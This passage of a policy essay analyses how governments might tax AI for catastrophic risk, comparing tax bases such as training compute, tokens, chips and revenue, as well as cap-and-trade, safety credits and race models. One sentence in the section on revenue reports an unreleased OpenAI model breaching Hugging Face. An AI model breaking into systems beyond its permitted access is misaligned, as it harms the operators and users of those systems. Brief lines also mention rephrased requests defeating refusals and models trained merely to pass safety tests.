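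The government then had to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2010 a group of federal agencies settled on about $21. The first Trump administration used between $1 and $7, the Biden administration raised it to $51, and in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency adopted $190. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group. For its lower figures, the first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States and discounted the future more steeply. The same two choices affect an AI tax. A tax based on deaths worldwide is more than 20 times as high as one based only on American deaths, and the choice of discount rate can raise it further.

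The economist Martin Weitzman went further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), arguing that uncertainty about extreme outcomes is itself a reason to act, because the least likely cases can account for most of the expected loss. This happens when losses have a "fat tail", meaning that as disasters get larger, their probability falls more slowly than their size grows. In the example below, each loss is ten times larger than the one above it but only five times less likely.

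| Loss | Chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 10% | $100 billion |
| $10 trillion | 2% | $200 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.4% | $400 billion |
| $1 quadrillion | 0.08% | $800 billion |

The rarest disaster accounts for more than half of the total, and further rows would add more. Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss has no upper limit, because a short record can never rule out the worst cases. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that this requires people to give up nearly everything to avoid a tiny chance of catastrophe, which nobody does. Weitzman agreed that some cap was necessary. For AI, counting only the lives of living Americans gives a cap of $3.4 quadrillion.

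Even with the cap, an official who is unsure of the probability should average the possibilities. If one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100 are equally plausible, the average is about 0.34% and the tax is $11.4 trillion, 99% of which comes from the highest estimate. If the official instead gives one in 100 a 1% chance of being right and one in a million a 99% chance, the tax is $343 billion. The tax should therefore not be zero unless the benefits cancel the damage, but its size depends on how much weight the official gives the highest estimate. Lashkari raises a stricter rule from the economics of ambiguity, under which a cautious planner assumes the worst probability he can't exclude. Here that is one in 100, and the resulting tax would amount to a ban.

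A tax that is too high also has costs. Suppose the developer earns $5 billion from the release that brings other people $50 billion. If the true risk is one in a million, a tax that stops the release wastes about $52 billion. If the true risk is one in 10,000, allowing the release loses $285 billion on average. An official who thinks there is more than about a 15% chance that the higher figure is right should stop the release. People who follow AI closely would probably disagree about whether the chance is above or below 15%.

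Governments introduced carbon taxes despite the same type of dispute, because everybody agrees on what a tonne is. Sweden began charging about €25 a tonne in 1991 and has since raised the rate above €100, while watching how much fuel people burned. An official who began with a tax of $3.4 billion on each release of an AI model would have to say which releases count and why the tax should be higher for some than for others. If no catastrophe followed, the official would not know whether the tax had been high enough.

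## Could compute, data, tokens or revenue be taxed in place of risk?

Governments often tax something they can measure because they can't measure the harm. They charge duty on spirits by the litre, although the harm comes from violence, crashes and liver disease, and most drinkers cause little of it. A government that can't put a probability on an AI catastrophe could likewise tax a model's training data, the compute used to train it, the tokens it generates, the chips it runs on or the revenue it earns.

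A good substitute for risk as the tax base should rise and fall with catastrophic risk, because otherwise companies can respond to the tax without becoming any safer. Inspectors must also be able to measure it, and companies should find it hard to pay less while doing the same dangerous thing.

### Training data

In 2023, two entrants in a hackathon on AI governance proposed a tax on training data to slow progress towards AGI. They saw that a flat charge per byte would hit the wrong people. Someone who counts the commonest English words across the whole internet uses a huge amount of text and endangers nobody. They therefore multiplied the amount of data by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets:

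fee = parameters × bytes of training data × rate − allowance

tax = fee for the model after training − fee for the model before training

The fee never falls below zero, so the allowance exempts small models. The rate depends on the type of data, since a picture takes up far more bytes than a sentence. The formula subtracts the earlier fee, so a company that continues training an existing model pays only for what it adds and can't escape the tax by training in many small steps.

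The proposal sets its rate so that ChatGPT would have owed $1 billion, about 200 times the cost of training it. It assumes 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, which gives a rate of about $1.27 × 10<sup>-16</sup> per byte per parameter. At that rate, a model that detects skin cancer, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of data, would owe 73 cents.

The formula separates these two models very well, but an inspector would struggle to determine how much data ChatGPT had used. The 45 terabytes were web text that OpenAI collected for GPT-3, an earlier model, and then filtered down to about 570 gigabytes. Counting only the filtered text cuts the tax from $1 billion to about $13 million. A developer could cut it further by training on less but better text, or on problems that the model itself produces, where nobody has agreed what counts as a byte of data. The proposal would make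 companies keep logs of what passes through their chips and would treat deleting them as tax evasion. But the logs might look the same whether a model was trained five times on one library or once on five libraries.

One reader of the proposal suggested charging companies only for models above some share of the leading model's size, such as 30%, because companies that are catching up add less risk. The official would then have to know the leading model's size, and companies now rarely publish that figure.

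### Training runs

Brian Slesinsky proposed a small tax on each request a program sends to a language model, to discourage people from leaving a model running in a loop. He thought AI was relatively safe while a person read every answer before asking the next question. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* (2023), objected that such a tax would encourage developers to use the most powerful model they could get. If a task takes 20 requests to a small model or one to a large model, a tax of one cent per request adds 20 cents to the cost of using the small model and one cent to the cost of using the large one.

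Mowshowitz preferred to tax training runs, where he sees the biggest danger, with a charge that rises faster than model size, data and compute. Developers measure compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. He named no rates, so the table uses invented ones. Both taxes in the table charge $10 billion for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about the size of the largest current runs.

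| Size of the run | Tax proportional to compute | Tax proportional to the square of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | $100 million | $1 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The steeper tax barely taxes small models, but it gives companies a reason to split up training. Ten runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP owe $1 billion in total, a tenth of the tax on one run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Ten separate models would be much less capable than one large one, but a company could train a single model in ten stages and declare each stage as a run. The tax therefore has to count all the compute that has gone into a model, much as the data tax counts all the data.

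Large training runs are hard to hide. At the training speed Meta reported for Llama 3.1, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take nearly 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips three months, and at about $30,000 each those chips cost more than $1 billion. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists ways to track such runs, including reports from cloud providers and developers, an international register of AI chips, and monitoring that reveals how a customer uses the chips without exposing the customer's secrets.

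Governments have already written training compute into law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Mowshowitz adds that if a company hides a run, officials can still check whether anyone paid the tax on the finished model. A tax on calls to models, by contrast, would have to reach every student with a downloaded model and every company that uses its own model internally.

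### How better algorithms shrink the tax

Training compute is a reasonable guide to danger only while reaching a given level of ability takes a fixed amount of compute, and the amount needed keeps falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continues, a compute tax on a model with the same abilities would fall quickly.

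| Months from now | Compute needed for the same ability | Proportional tax | Squared tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 8 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 16 | 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $2.5 billion | $625 million |
| 24 | 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $1.25 billion | $156 million |

The steeper tax, which looked better suited to catastrophic risk, also shrinks faster. The halving time is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months, so after two years the squared tax on the same ability could be anywhere from about $13 million to $930 million.

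Some of this decline is appropriate, since a model adds less risk once rivals offer the same ability. But a frontier developer could also use better algorithms to build a far more dangerous model with the same 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and it would still pay $10 billion. To keep up, a government using the proportional tax would have to almost triple the rate every year, and it would learn from the companies it was taxing how much efficiency had improved.

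A tax on training compute may even speed up its own decline. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that the restrictions the United States began placing on exports of advanced chips to China in 2022 pushed Chinese developers to find cheaper methods. They credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with matching frontier models at a fraction of the cost, partly by using only some of the model's parameters at a time. They welcome this because they want AI to use less electricity. The tax would give every developer the same reason to economize, and the savings would make powerful models cheaper for everybody.

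A developer can also shift compute from training to inference, the computing a model does when somebody uses it. Models that reason at length before answering get better results without a larger training run. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that a developer could cut training compute by roughly a factor of ten if it used 10 to 100 times more compute on each answer. Under the squared tax, that tenfold cut reduces a $10 billion bill to $100 million.

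Inference already uses a great deal of compute. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average answer from a model with half a trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP. OpenAI was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day, so its answers would have used roughly 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a year, not far below a frontier training run. Using 100 times more compute on every answer would be prohibitively expensive, but somebody who wants help with a biological weapon needs only a few answers, and the extra compute for each would take one H100 chip about four minutes.

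### Tokens

A tax on inference could apply to tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a percentage surcharge on tokens when a company sells them. At a 10% rate, an AI company would owe ten cents on $1 of tokens. The tax would cover only final consumers' use, so a company that buys tokens to run a chatbot for other businesses would not pay, and AI companies with small revenues would be exempt. The country where the customer is would collect the tax, even if it has no AI companies or data centres of its own.

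Companies have an incentive to under-report their tokens, so Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers check the count in three stages. The provider first compares the reported tokens with its own records. If that fails, it charges a standard amount for that type of model, as Norway does when it taxes oil companies on an official price instead of the price they declare. As a last resort, auditors inspect the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages have unsolved problems, so for now the tax would need these intrusive inspections.

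Tokens are also hard to define as a unit of tax. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number also varies by language. *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* (National Law Review) notes that a less efficient model may use far more tokens for the same task, so a business's tax would depend on which model it chose. In *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks how anyone would identify a single token.

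Companies could also avoid the tax by running a free, downloadable model on their own machines. Irwin and colleagues treat this as an open research problem and suggest tracking advanced chips.

They prefer tokens to FLOP because tokens are a steadier measure of the work AI takes from people. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed to write a thousand tokens of website code, the FLOP tax on that code halves but the token tax stays the same. That is a good argument for a tax meant to replace lost income tax, which is their purpose, but a token tax does little about catastrophic risk. Suppose an answer that helps a terrorist is 750 tokens long and tokens sell at $10 per million. The tax on it would be less than a tenth of a cent, the same as on 750 tokens of homework help. A company that uses a powerful model internally to design the next one sells no tokens and owes no tax, although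 many researchers consider this among the most dangerous uses of AI.

### Chips, revenue and profit

Mowshowitz also suggests taxing the chips themselves, either once, at manufacture or sale, or every year. Few companies make advanced chips, and inspectors can count the chips. A yearly tax would also produce a register of who owns them. A 20% tax on a $30,000 chip would be $6,000 whether the owner used it to train a frontier model or to forecast the weather. A tax on sales alone would favour companies that had already bought their chips and would tempt others to smuggle theirs.

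Revenue is easy to measure because companies already keep audited accounts. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen prefer to address the dangers of large models by taxing profit, and suggest taxing whatever a company earns above an ordinary return. They admit that this doesn't put a price on any particular harm. They worry that companies would restructure to avoid a tax with a size threshold, such as a number of parameters.

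Profit is currently a poor tax base. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. An excess-profit tax would collect nothing from them. A revenue tax would, but it would miss a dangerous model that is given away or still being tested, because that model has no sales. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face in 2026, for example, was unreleased.

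Faivre and Cen also consider lowering the tax for companies whose models do well on safety benchmarks. This ties the tax more closely to risk than any other adjustment, but they warn that companies may learn to pass the tests without reducing the danger.

| Tax base | Does it follow catastrophic risk? | Can inspectors measure it? | How can companies avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data × parameters | Loosely | Poorly, since nobody agrees which bytes count | Use less but better data |
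| Training compute | Fairly well now, less each year | Well, for large runs | Use better algorithms or spend more on inference |
| Tokens sold | Hardly | Partly, from billing records | Run models in-house |
| Chips | Loosely | Well | Buy early, smuggle or train abroad |
| Revenue | Hardly | Well | Give models away or book sales elsewhere |

Training compute is a better tax base for catastrophic risk than data, tokens or revenue. A government that taxed it would need to revise the rate at least once a year, and the tax would still miss danger that comes from inference.

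### Choosing a limit and letting the price follow

All these taxes still need a rate. In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (1971), William Baumol and Wallace Oates proposed a way to set one for pollution without calculating the damage from each unit of smoke, which they thought officials would never be able to do. A government could decide how much pollution to accept, charge every polluter the same price per unit, and adjust the price until the total fell to that level. Baumol and Oates showed that a uniform price reaches the target at the lowest total cost.

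Suppose three companies each plan ten training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP next year, and the government wants no more than 20 runs in total. Giving up a run costs company A $10 million, company B $30 million and company C $50 million. If the government orders each company to cut its training by a third, the cuts cost $300 million. If it instead charges $20 million per run, A gives up all ten of its runs, which costs it $100 million, while B and C pay the charge and keep training. The government reaches the same limit at a third of the cost, without knowing what a run is worth to any of the companies.

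A government can get the same result through cap-and-trade, by selling 20 permits and letting companies trade them. The price then settles somewhere between $10 million and $30 million. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) found that a fixed quantity is better than a tax when damage rises steeply. If AI becomes much more dangerous beyond some amount of compute, a cap would keep companies below that amount, while a tax set slightly too low could let them exceed it.

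*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scheme of this kind, taken from a preferred future that Larsen and colleagues (2026) call "Plan A". Countries would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the total production of robots and compute. Companies would bid for freely tradable permits to build, and the state would pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". The permits would be harder to evade than a tax on existing machines because companies would have to buy them before building, especially if inspectors watch the zones closely.

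Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade system for AI aims instead to reduce electricity use and help universities and small companies compete. They describe two common ways that existing emissions schemes give out free permits. Under grandfathering, each company gets permits for a fixed share of its past emissions. If a compute scheme gave companies permits for 90% of their past use, the largest developers would receive nearly all the permits and a newcomer would receive none. Under benchmarking, a company's allowance depends on how much it produces and how efficiently the regulator thinks it should produce. This rewards efficiency, but a company that doubles its output gets twice as many permits, so the total has no firm limit. A government worried about catastrophe would need that limit, and would do better to auction the permits.

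Even a firm cap on total compute has two weaknesses. A company could buy all 20 permits in the example and use them for one run of 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which may be more dangerous than 20 separate runs, so each run would need its own limit. Better algorithms also weaken a cap, as they do a tax. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the cap would have to shrink by about 65% a year to keep the best models at the same level of ability.

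Baumol and Oates accepted that somebody would have to set the standard without knowing the ideal one. Doctors can report how many people fall ill at each level of smoke and suggest a new standard, but an AI regulator would have few comparable reports of harm.

### What lawmakers had proposed by late 2026

By late 2026, American politicians had proposed many taxes on AI, mostly for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, groups the options by purpose: sharing the gains more fairly, dealing with specific harms, and giving the public a stake in AI companies. Most of the proposals below are still at an early stage.

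| Proposal | Stage reached in 2026 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Introduced in the Senate on 18 June | Public stake and shared gains |
| Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Part of his "AI for America" roadmap | Support for workers, infrastructure and the environment |
| Elizabeth Warren's tax on data centres' energy use | Public call for a tax | Costs of data centres |
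| Ron Wyden's data centre plan | Draft from Senate committee staff, 6 August | Ending tax breaks, helping workers and communities |
| Virginia's data centre electricity tax | Lawmakers approved it in budget negotiations | Revenue and costs of data centres |

Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax that large AI companies pay in shares. Al Jazeera's *Who Will Pay Taxes in the Age of AI?* (2026, in Arabic), citing the New York Times, reports that half of each company's shares would go into a fund that pays returns to citizens, as Alaska's oil fund does. Kelly's fund would draw on contributions from technology companies. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that Wyden's draft would end federal incentives for data centres, including the rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment at once. Virginia's tax appears to be the first in the United States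 tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. Ohio and Utah have also moved to limit data-centre incentives or put conditions on them.

All four senators caucus with the Democrats, and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 2026, so the federal proposals had little chance of passing that year. But Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation, while most other AI rules would need 60 votes in the Senate.

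Not all Republicans oppose the general idea. A Cato Institute (2026) article against such taxes notes that President Trump has said he wants AI companies to "give something back to the public". OpenAI has proposed that the government own stakes in AI companies, and Dario Amodei has called for taxes to share the gains if AI displaces many workers.

Ramzanali's list from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator is the widest survey. It contains ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation and five general tax reforms. He doesn't recommend any one of them. His stated aims are raising revenue, making data centres pay for the costs they impose on communities, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking economic and political power. None of the 34 proposals would tax training runs as such or catastrophic risk.

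So the proposals for taxes aimed at catastrophe have come from people outside government, such as Mowshowitz and the hackathon entrants. Politicians have an obvious reason to prefer the other taxes, because voters can see a higher electricity bill or a lost job. Ramzanali also cites a poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

Sanders's bill might still affect catastrophic risk, because it would change who makes the decisions. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* presents the bill as a way to give the public a voice inside the largest AI companies as well as money. In Coase's terms, this is close to the solution in which one owner buys all the affected land. A government with half the votes could block a release that would earn $5 billion but impose an expected loss of $3.4 trillion on its citizens. But the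 fund would also receive half the profits, and citizens who had come to rely on its payments might vote for the release. Al Jazeera reports that critics see a conflict between the state's role as regulator and its interest as an owner.

### Money or restraint

Tracy Gordon and Elena Spatoulas Patel of the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, think the debate turned to which tax to choose before settling what the tax was for. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* (2026), they argue that slowing AI and raising money are conflicting goals. Patel and Aparna Mathur surveyed the proposals for the Brookings Institution in *Taxing artificial intelligence: What's on the table, and what's at stake* (October 2026).

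To illustrate the conflict with invented figures, suppose companies would spend $100 billion a year on training compute without a tax, and each percentage point of tax reduces that spending by $1 billion.

| Tax rate | Spending on training compute | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 billion | $9 billion |
| 50% | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| 90% | $10 billion | $9 billion |

The 10% tax and the 90% tax raise the same amount, but the first barely slows AI and the second nearly stops large training runs. A government that wants money for displaced workers should choose a rate near the middle, and it would then have a reason to oppose any further fall in training. Better algorithms reduce revenue at every rate. Gordon and Patel conclude that broader taxes on income from capital would do more for the budget. Even in the most optimistic AI scenario they cite, federal debt would rise from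 101% of GDP today to about 126% in 2056.

This is a strong objection to a compute tax meant to raise revenue, but a weaker one to a tax meant to prevent harm. A Pigouvian tax that stops a dangerous activity has succeeded even if it raises nothing.

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) rejects the tax on broader grounds. He starts from a standard result in tax theory, due to Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, that governments should not tax goods used to make other goods. Compute goes into drug discovery, fraud detection and medical imaging, so a tax on it raises the price of all of them. He quotes the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. He also doubts that lawmakers could define taxable compute without either leaving loopholes or taxing everything with a processor.

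His argument from Diamond and Mirrlees applies to taxes meant to raise revenue. It doesn't rule out taxing an input because it harms other people, as many governments do with coal. Albrecht accepts Pigou's rule in principle but thinks each user of compute may benefit others without charging them, by helping to make the technology cheaper and more useful. In that case the right tax would be negative (a subsidy), which the formula for the ideal tax allows. He is wary of such arguments for either a tax or a subsidy, since people can easily assert that AI is wonderful or that it is going to kill us.

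The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours technology companies, adds that AI could revive productivity growth. Its *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) cites an official projection of 1.4% a year for 2025 to 2035, whereas growth often passed 3% in the 1960s. ITIF also expects a tax to push investment abroad. It writes almost entirely about jobs and growth, because most supporters of the tax do, and leaves out the possibility of catastrophe. The Tax Foundation, another critic, warns against designing tax policy for "outlandish AI technology scenarios". That is sensible for a tax meant to replace lost wages, but a tax on catastrophic risk has to account for unlikely events.

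A very low tax on compute could still be useful because it could fund inspectors, who cost little by the standards of the industry. Faivre and Cen report that for the 2026 fiscal year Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates AI models. A 0.1% tax on $100 billion of training compute would raise about $100 million, ten times that amount, and would hardly change what anyone trained.

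## Would a tax make developers safer or only slow them down?

A tax per mile would make people drive less, but not more carefully. A flat tax on training compute has the same limit. Suppose a company can spend $1 billion on safeguards that halve a model's added risk, from one in a million to one in two million. Under the ideal tax, the safeguards cut its tax bill from $3.4 billion to $1.7 billion, so it buys them. Under a flat compute tax, the safeguards don't lower its bill, and using compute to test them raises it.

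Slowing down can also reduce risk if researchers use the extra time for safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability level, but it also keeps the lab at each level longer, which adds risk.

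In the model's starting case, the lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, as in the AI Futures Project's worked example. Moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the chance to 51% without delaying any new capability. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance by less than one more percentage point. In this model, then, how the lab divides its compute matters much more than how fast it develops new capabilities, and a flat tax doesn't directly affect that division.

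### When dearer compute raises the risk

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked what happens to safety when the price of compute rises for developers who are racing one another. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)<sup>β</sup>

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)<sup>α</sup> ÷ performance<sup>θ</sup>

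A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is 2, a system that performs 1% better is about 2% less safe for the same safety spending. Safety means the odds against the system causing a disaster, so a safety level of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 10% chance of disaster.

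A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of all developers' total performance. The winner collects a prize, but if any developer causes a disaster, nobody collects anything and each developer suffers a loss. That loss covers only the harm to the developer itself, so harm to the public doesn't affect its decisions.

Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, raising the price of compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. When compute is more expensive, developers buy less of it for safety, which makes their systems more dangerous, but they also build less capable systems, which are easier to make safe if θ is high.

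The table uses their formulas to show what happens to two identical developers when the price of compute doubles. Performance and safety both grow with the square root of compute (α = β = 0.5), and a disaster costs each developer half the value of the prize. At the old price, each developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance that at least one does is 19%.

| θ | Change in compute each developer buys | Chance of a disaster after the price doubles |
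|---|---|---|
| 0 | −49% | 23.6% |
| 1 | −50% | 19.0% |
| 2 | −47% | 17.8% |

The price rise roughly halves compute use in every row, but the danger grows in the first row, stays the same in the second and shrinks slightly in the third. The tax would look successful in all three cases to an official who measured only how much compute companies bought.

Nobody has measured θ for catastrophic risk. Jensen and colleagues think a significant trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely, but they cite a study in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew. A chatbot's harmlessness may be weak evidence of whether people can control a system more capable than they are. Their model also doesn't allow a developer to drop out of the race, which a tax of several billion dollars might well cause. They checked their claims by solving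 the model for many sets of parameter values, but did not prove them.

In the model, a very large subsidy to one developer makes everyone safer, because its rivals can no longer compete and it has room to be careful. A small subsidy can do harm, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. Subsidizing the more careful developer can also backfire. If it is more careful in the sense that it fears a disaster more than its rival does, then for many parameter values it is better to subsidize the rival, which races less hard once it is ahead. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that price changes alone don't look especially promising, and that taxes or subsidies tied to conduct, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work much better.

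### A tax that changed the recipe

Britain's soft drinks levy shows what a tax tied to conduct can do. The government announced it in March 2016 and began charging manufacturers and importers in April 2018, at rates based on a drink's sugar content.

| Sugar per 100 ml | Levy per litre in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 g | None |
| 5 g to less than 8 g | 18p |
| 8 g or more | 24p |

Companies had two years to change their recipes, and many did. The makers of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, cut its sugar from 10.3 g to 4.7 g per 100 ml, which avoided a levy of 24p a litre. Coca-Cola kept its original recipe and paid the levy. Peter Scarborough and colleagues (2020, *PLOS Medicine*) found that by February 2019, 15% of the drinks on sale in British supermarkets had enough sugar to attract the levy, compared with the 49% that earlier trends predicted. Official monitoring found that the average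 sugar content of the drinks it covered fell by about 44% between 2015 and 2019. Sales of those drinks rose by about 15%, but the total sugar people consumed from them still fell.

The Treasury first expected to collect about £520 million in the first year but collected about £240 million, mostly because companies had removed the sugar. A flat tax of 24p on every litre would have raised more, but it would have given the makers of Irn-Bru no reason to cut its sugar.

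The tiers also give companies no tax incentive to cut more sugar once a drink is below 5 g, and many new recipes ended up just under that threshold. In 2025 the government decided to lower it to 4.5 g from 2028.

An AI tax could copy this design if a model's risk could be measured the way a drink's sugar content can. A laboratory can measure sugar cheaply, a second laboratory will get the same answer, and the result holds for every bottle. Sugar also causes the harm, so a company can't lower the reading without lowering the harm. Safety tests on AI models have none of these properties. A model that refuses to help with a weapon today may help next month, after somebody finds a new way to phrase the request or connects the model to better tools. A developer can also train a model to do well on the test without making it safer.

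A government could instead tie the tax to precautions that inspectors can see, such as protection against theft of the model or an outside audit before release. If passing the audit halved a $10 billion tax on a large training run, a company would spend up to $5 billion to pass. That would be a strong incentive to pass, but it would make the public safer only to the extent that the audit measured the right things.

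### Paying for safety

A government can also reward safety directly through a tax credit, which reduces a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on a chosen activity. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, has proposed a 25% credit for AI safety research. A company that spent $400 million on qualifying research would owe $100 million less in tax.

In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) propose a wider scheme that would combine a credit for AI safety research with incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products, and would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. They mainly argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. This makes a credit much easier to pass than a tax, but it also means a credit does nothing to discourage a dangerous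 release.

A 25% credit is also small compared with the problem. In the earlier example, the developer bears about one dollar in every 3,100 of the expected loss. If it considered only its own share, it would spend a dollar on safety only if that prevented at least $3,100 of expected harm to the country. The credit lowers that figure to $2,325, while society gains from any dollar that prevents more than a dollar of harm. Companies do spend more on safety than this, because customers and employees demand it and the law requires it. But to close the gap, a credit would have to cover 99.97% of the cost, which would leave the company almost no reason to spend the money well.

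Much of the credit would pay for research that companies would have done anyway. If the company spending $400 million raises its budget to $500 million because of the credit, the treasury gives up $125 million to get $100 million of extra research. Limiting the credit to spending above last year's level would fix most of this. A credit against income tax is worth nothing this year to an AI company without profits, unless the government pays it in cash.

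Companies may also relabel ordinary work as safety research. China once gave a lower tax rate to firms that reported research spending above a set share of sales. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, estimated that about 24% of the resulting increase in reported research was relabeled administrative spending. Safety research would be harder to check than research in general, because accountants are less familiar with the category and because engineers who fix a model's mistakes improve both its safety and the product.

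Promises of safety spending are hard to check even when they specify an amount. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team doing this research never received that compute.

A harder problem is that real safety research can make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer, came partly from researchers concerned with safety. It also turned language models into products that millions of people wanted to use. Suppose a piece of research raises the odds of avoiding a disaster by 10% but also makes the model 5% more capable. In Jensen and colleagues' model, if θ is 2, the extra capability lowers those odds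 by about 9%, which cancels almost all of the gain. If θ is 0, the whole gain remains. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing a lab's safety share before knowing how safety research works, unless that research also advances capability.

A credit would therefore work best if it covered a short list of activities with little commercial value, such as securing models against theft or paying independent evaluators, whose invoices a tax inspector can check, although this would leave out some of the most valuable research.

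Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers would discourage some abuse. But the government would first have to define "unsafe", and it has no measure of safety on which to base a definition. Unless the rules added a penalty, a company could lose only the tax benefits it had received, which would be far less than the harm from a serious accident.

### Taxing a company with market power

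The economist James Buchanan pointed out in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969) that a Pigouvian tax can do harm when the polluter is a monopolist. A monopolist already produces too little, to keep its price up, and a tax makes it produce even less.

Suppose one company sells AI subscriptions that each cost it $20 a month to provide. Nobody subscribes at $100 a month, and each dollar off the price brings in another million subscribers.

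| Harm to others per subscription | Best number of subscriptions | Monopolist without a tax | Monopolist taxed by the full harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 a month | 60 million | 40 million | 30 million |
| $60 a month | 20 million | 40 million | 10 million |

In the first row, the tax moves the company further from the best number of subscriptions, and society loses $250 million a month. In that case, the government ought to subsidize subscriptions despite the harm. In the second row, the tax is too high but still leaves society $150 million a month better off than no tax. A tax of $40 would be exactly right.

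Buchanan's objection matters most when the harm is small compared with the monopolist's mark-up. It would be a good reason for caution about taxing AI for electricity use or minor errors. For a release with expected damage of $340 billion, allowing for the mark-up would hardly change the tax. AI companies also compete with several close rivals and with models that anyone can download, although the cost of training keeps most newcomers out.

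Market power may even improve safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the danger tends to be lower when one developer is far ahead than when rivals are evenly matched or one has only a small lead. A tax that drove out weaker developers would raise prices for customers but take some competitive pressure off the survivor. Governments could hardly rely on this, since the survivor would also have more influence over its own regulation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that well-resourced AI firms may get the tax weakened until it protects them and shifts the cost to smaller companies and users.

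### One country's tax

A tax in one country can move dangerous work abroad, which economists call leakage. Suppose a US tax stops ten training runs at home. Some move to a country with weaker safeguards, where each is twice as risky, and the rest are cancelled. If four runs move, total risk falls by a fifth. If six move, it rises by a fifth. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* considers economic damage from an AI tax especially likely when the tax depends on location, such as a tax on domestic AI infrastructure.

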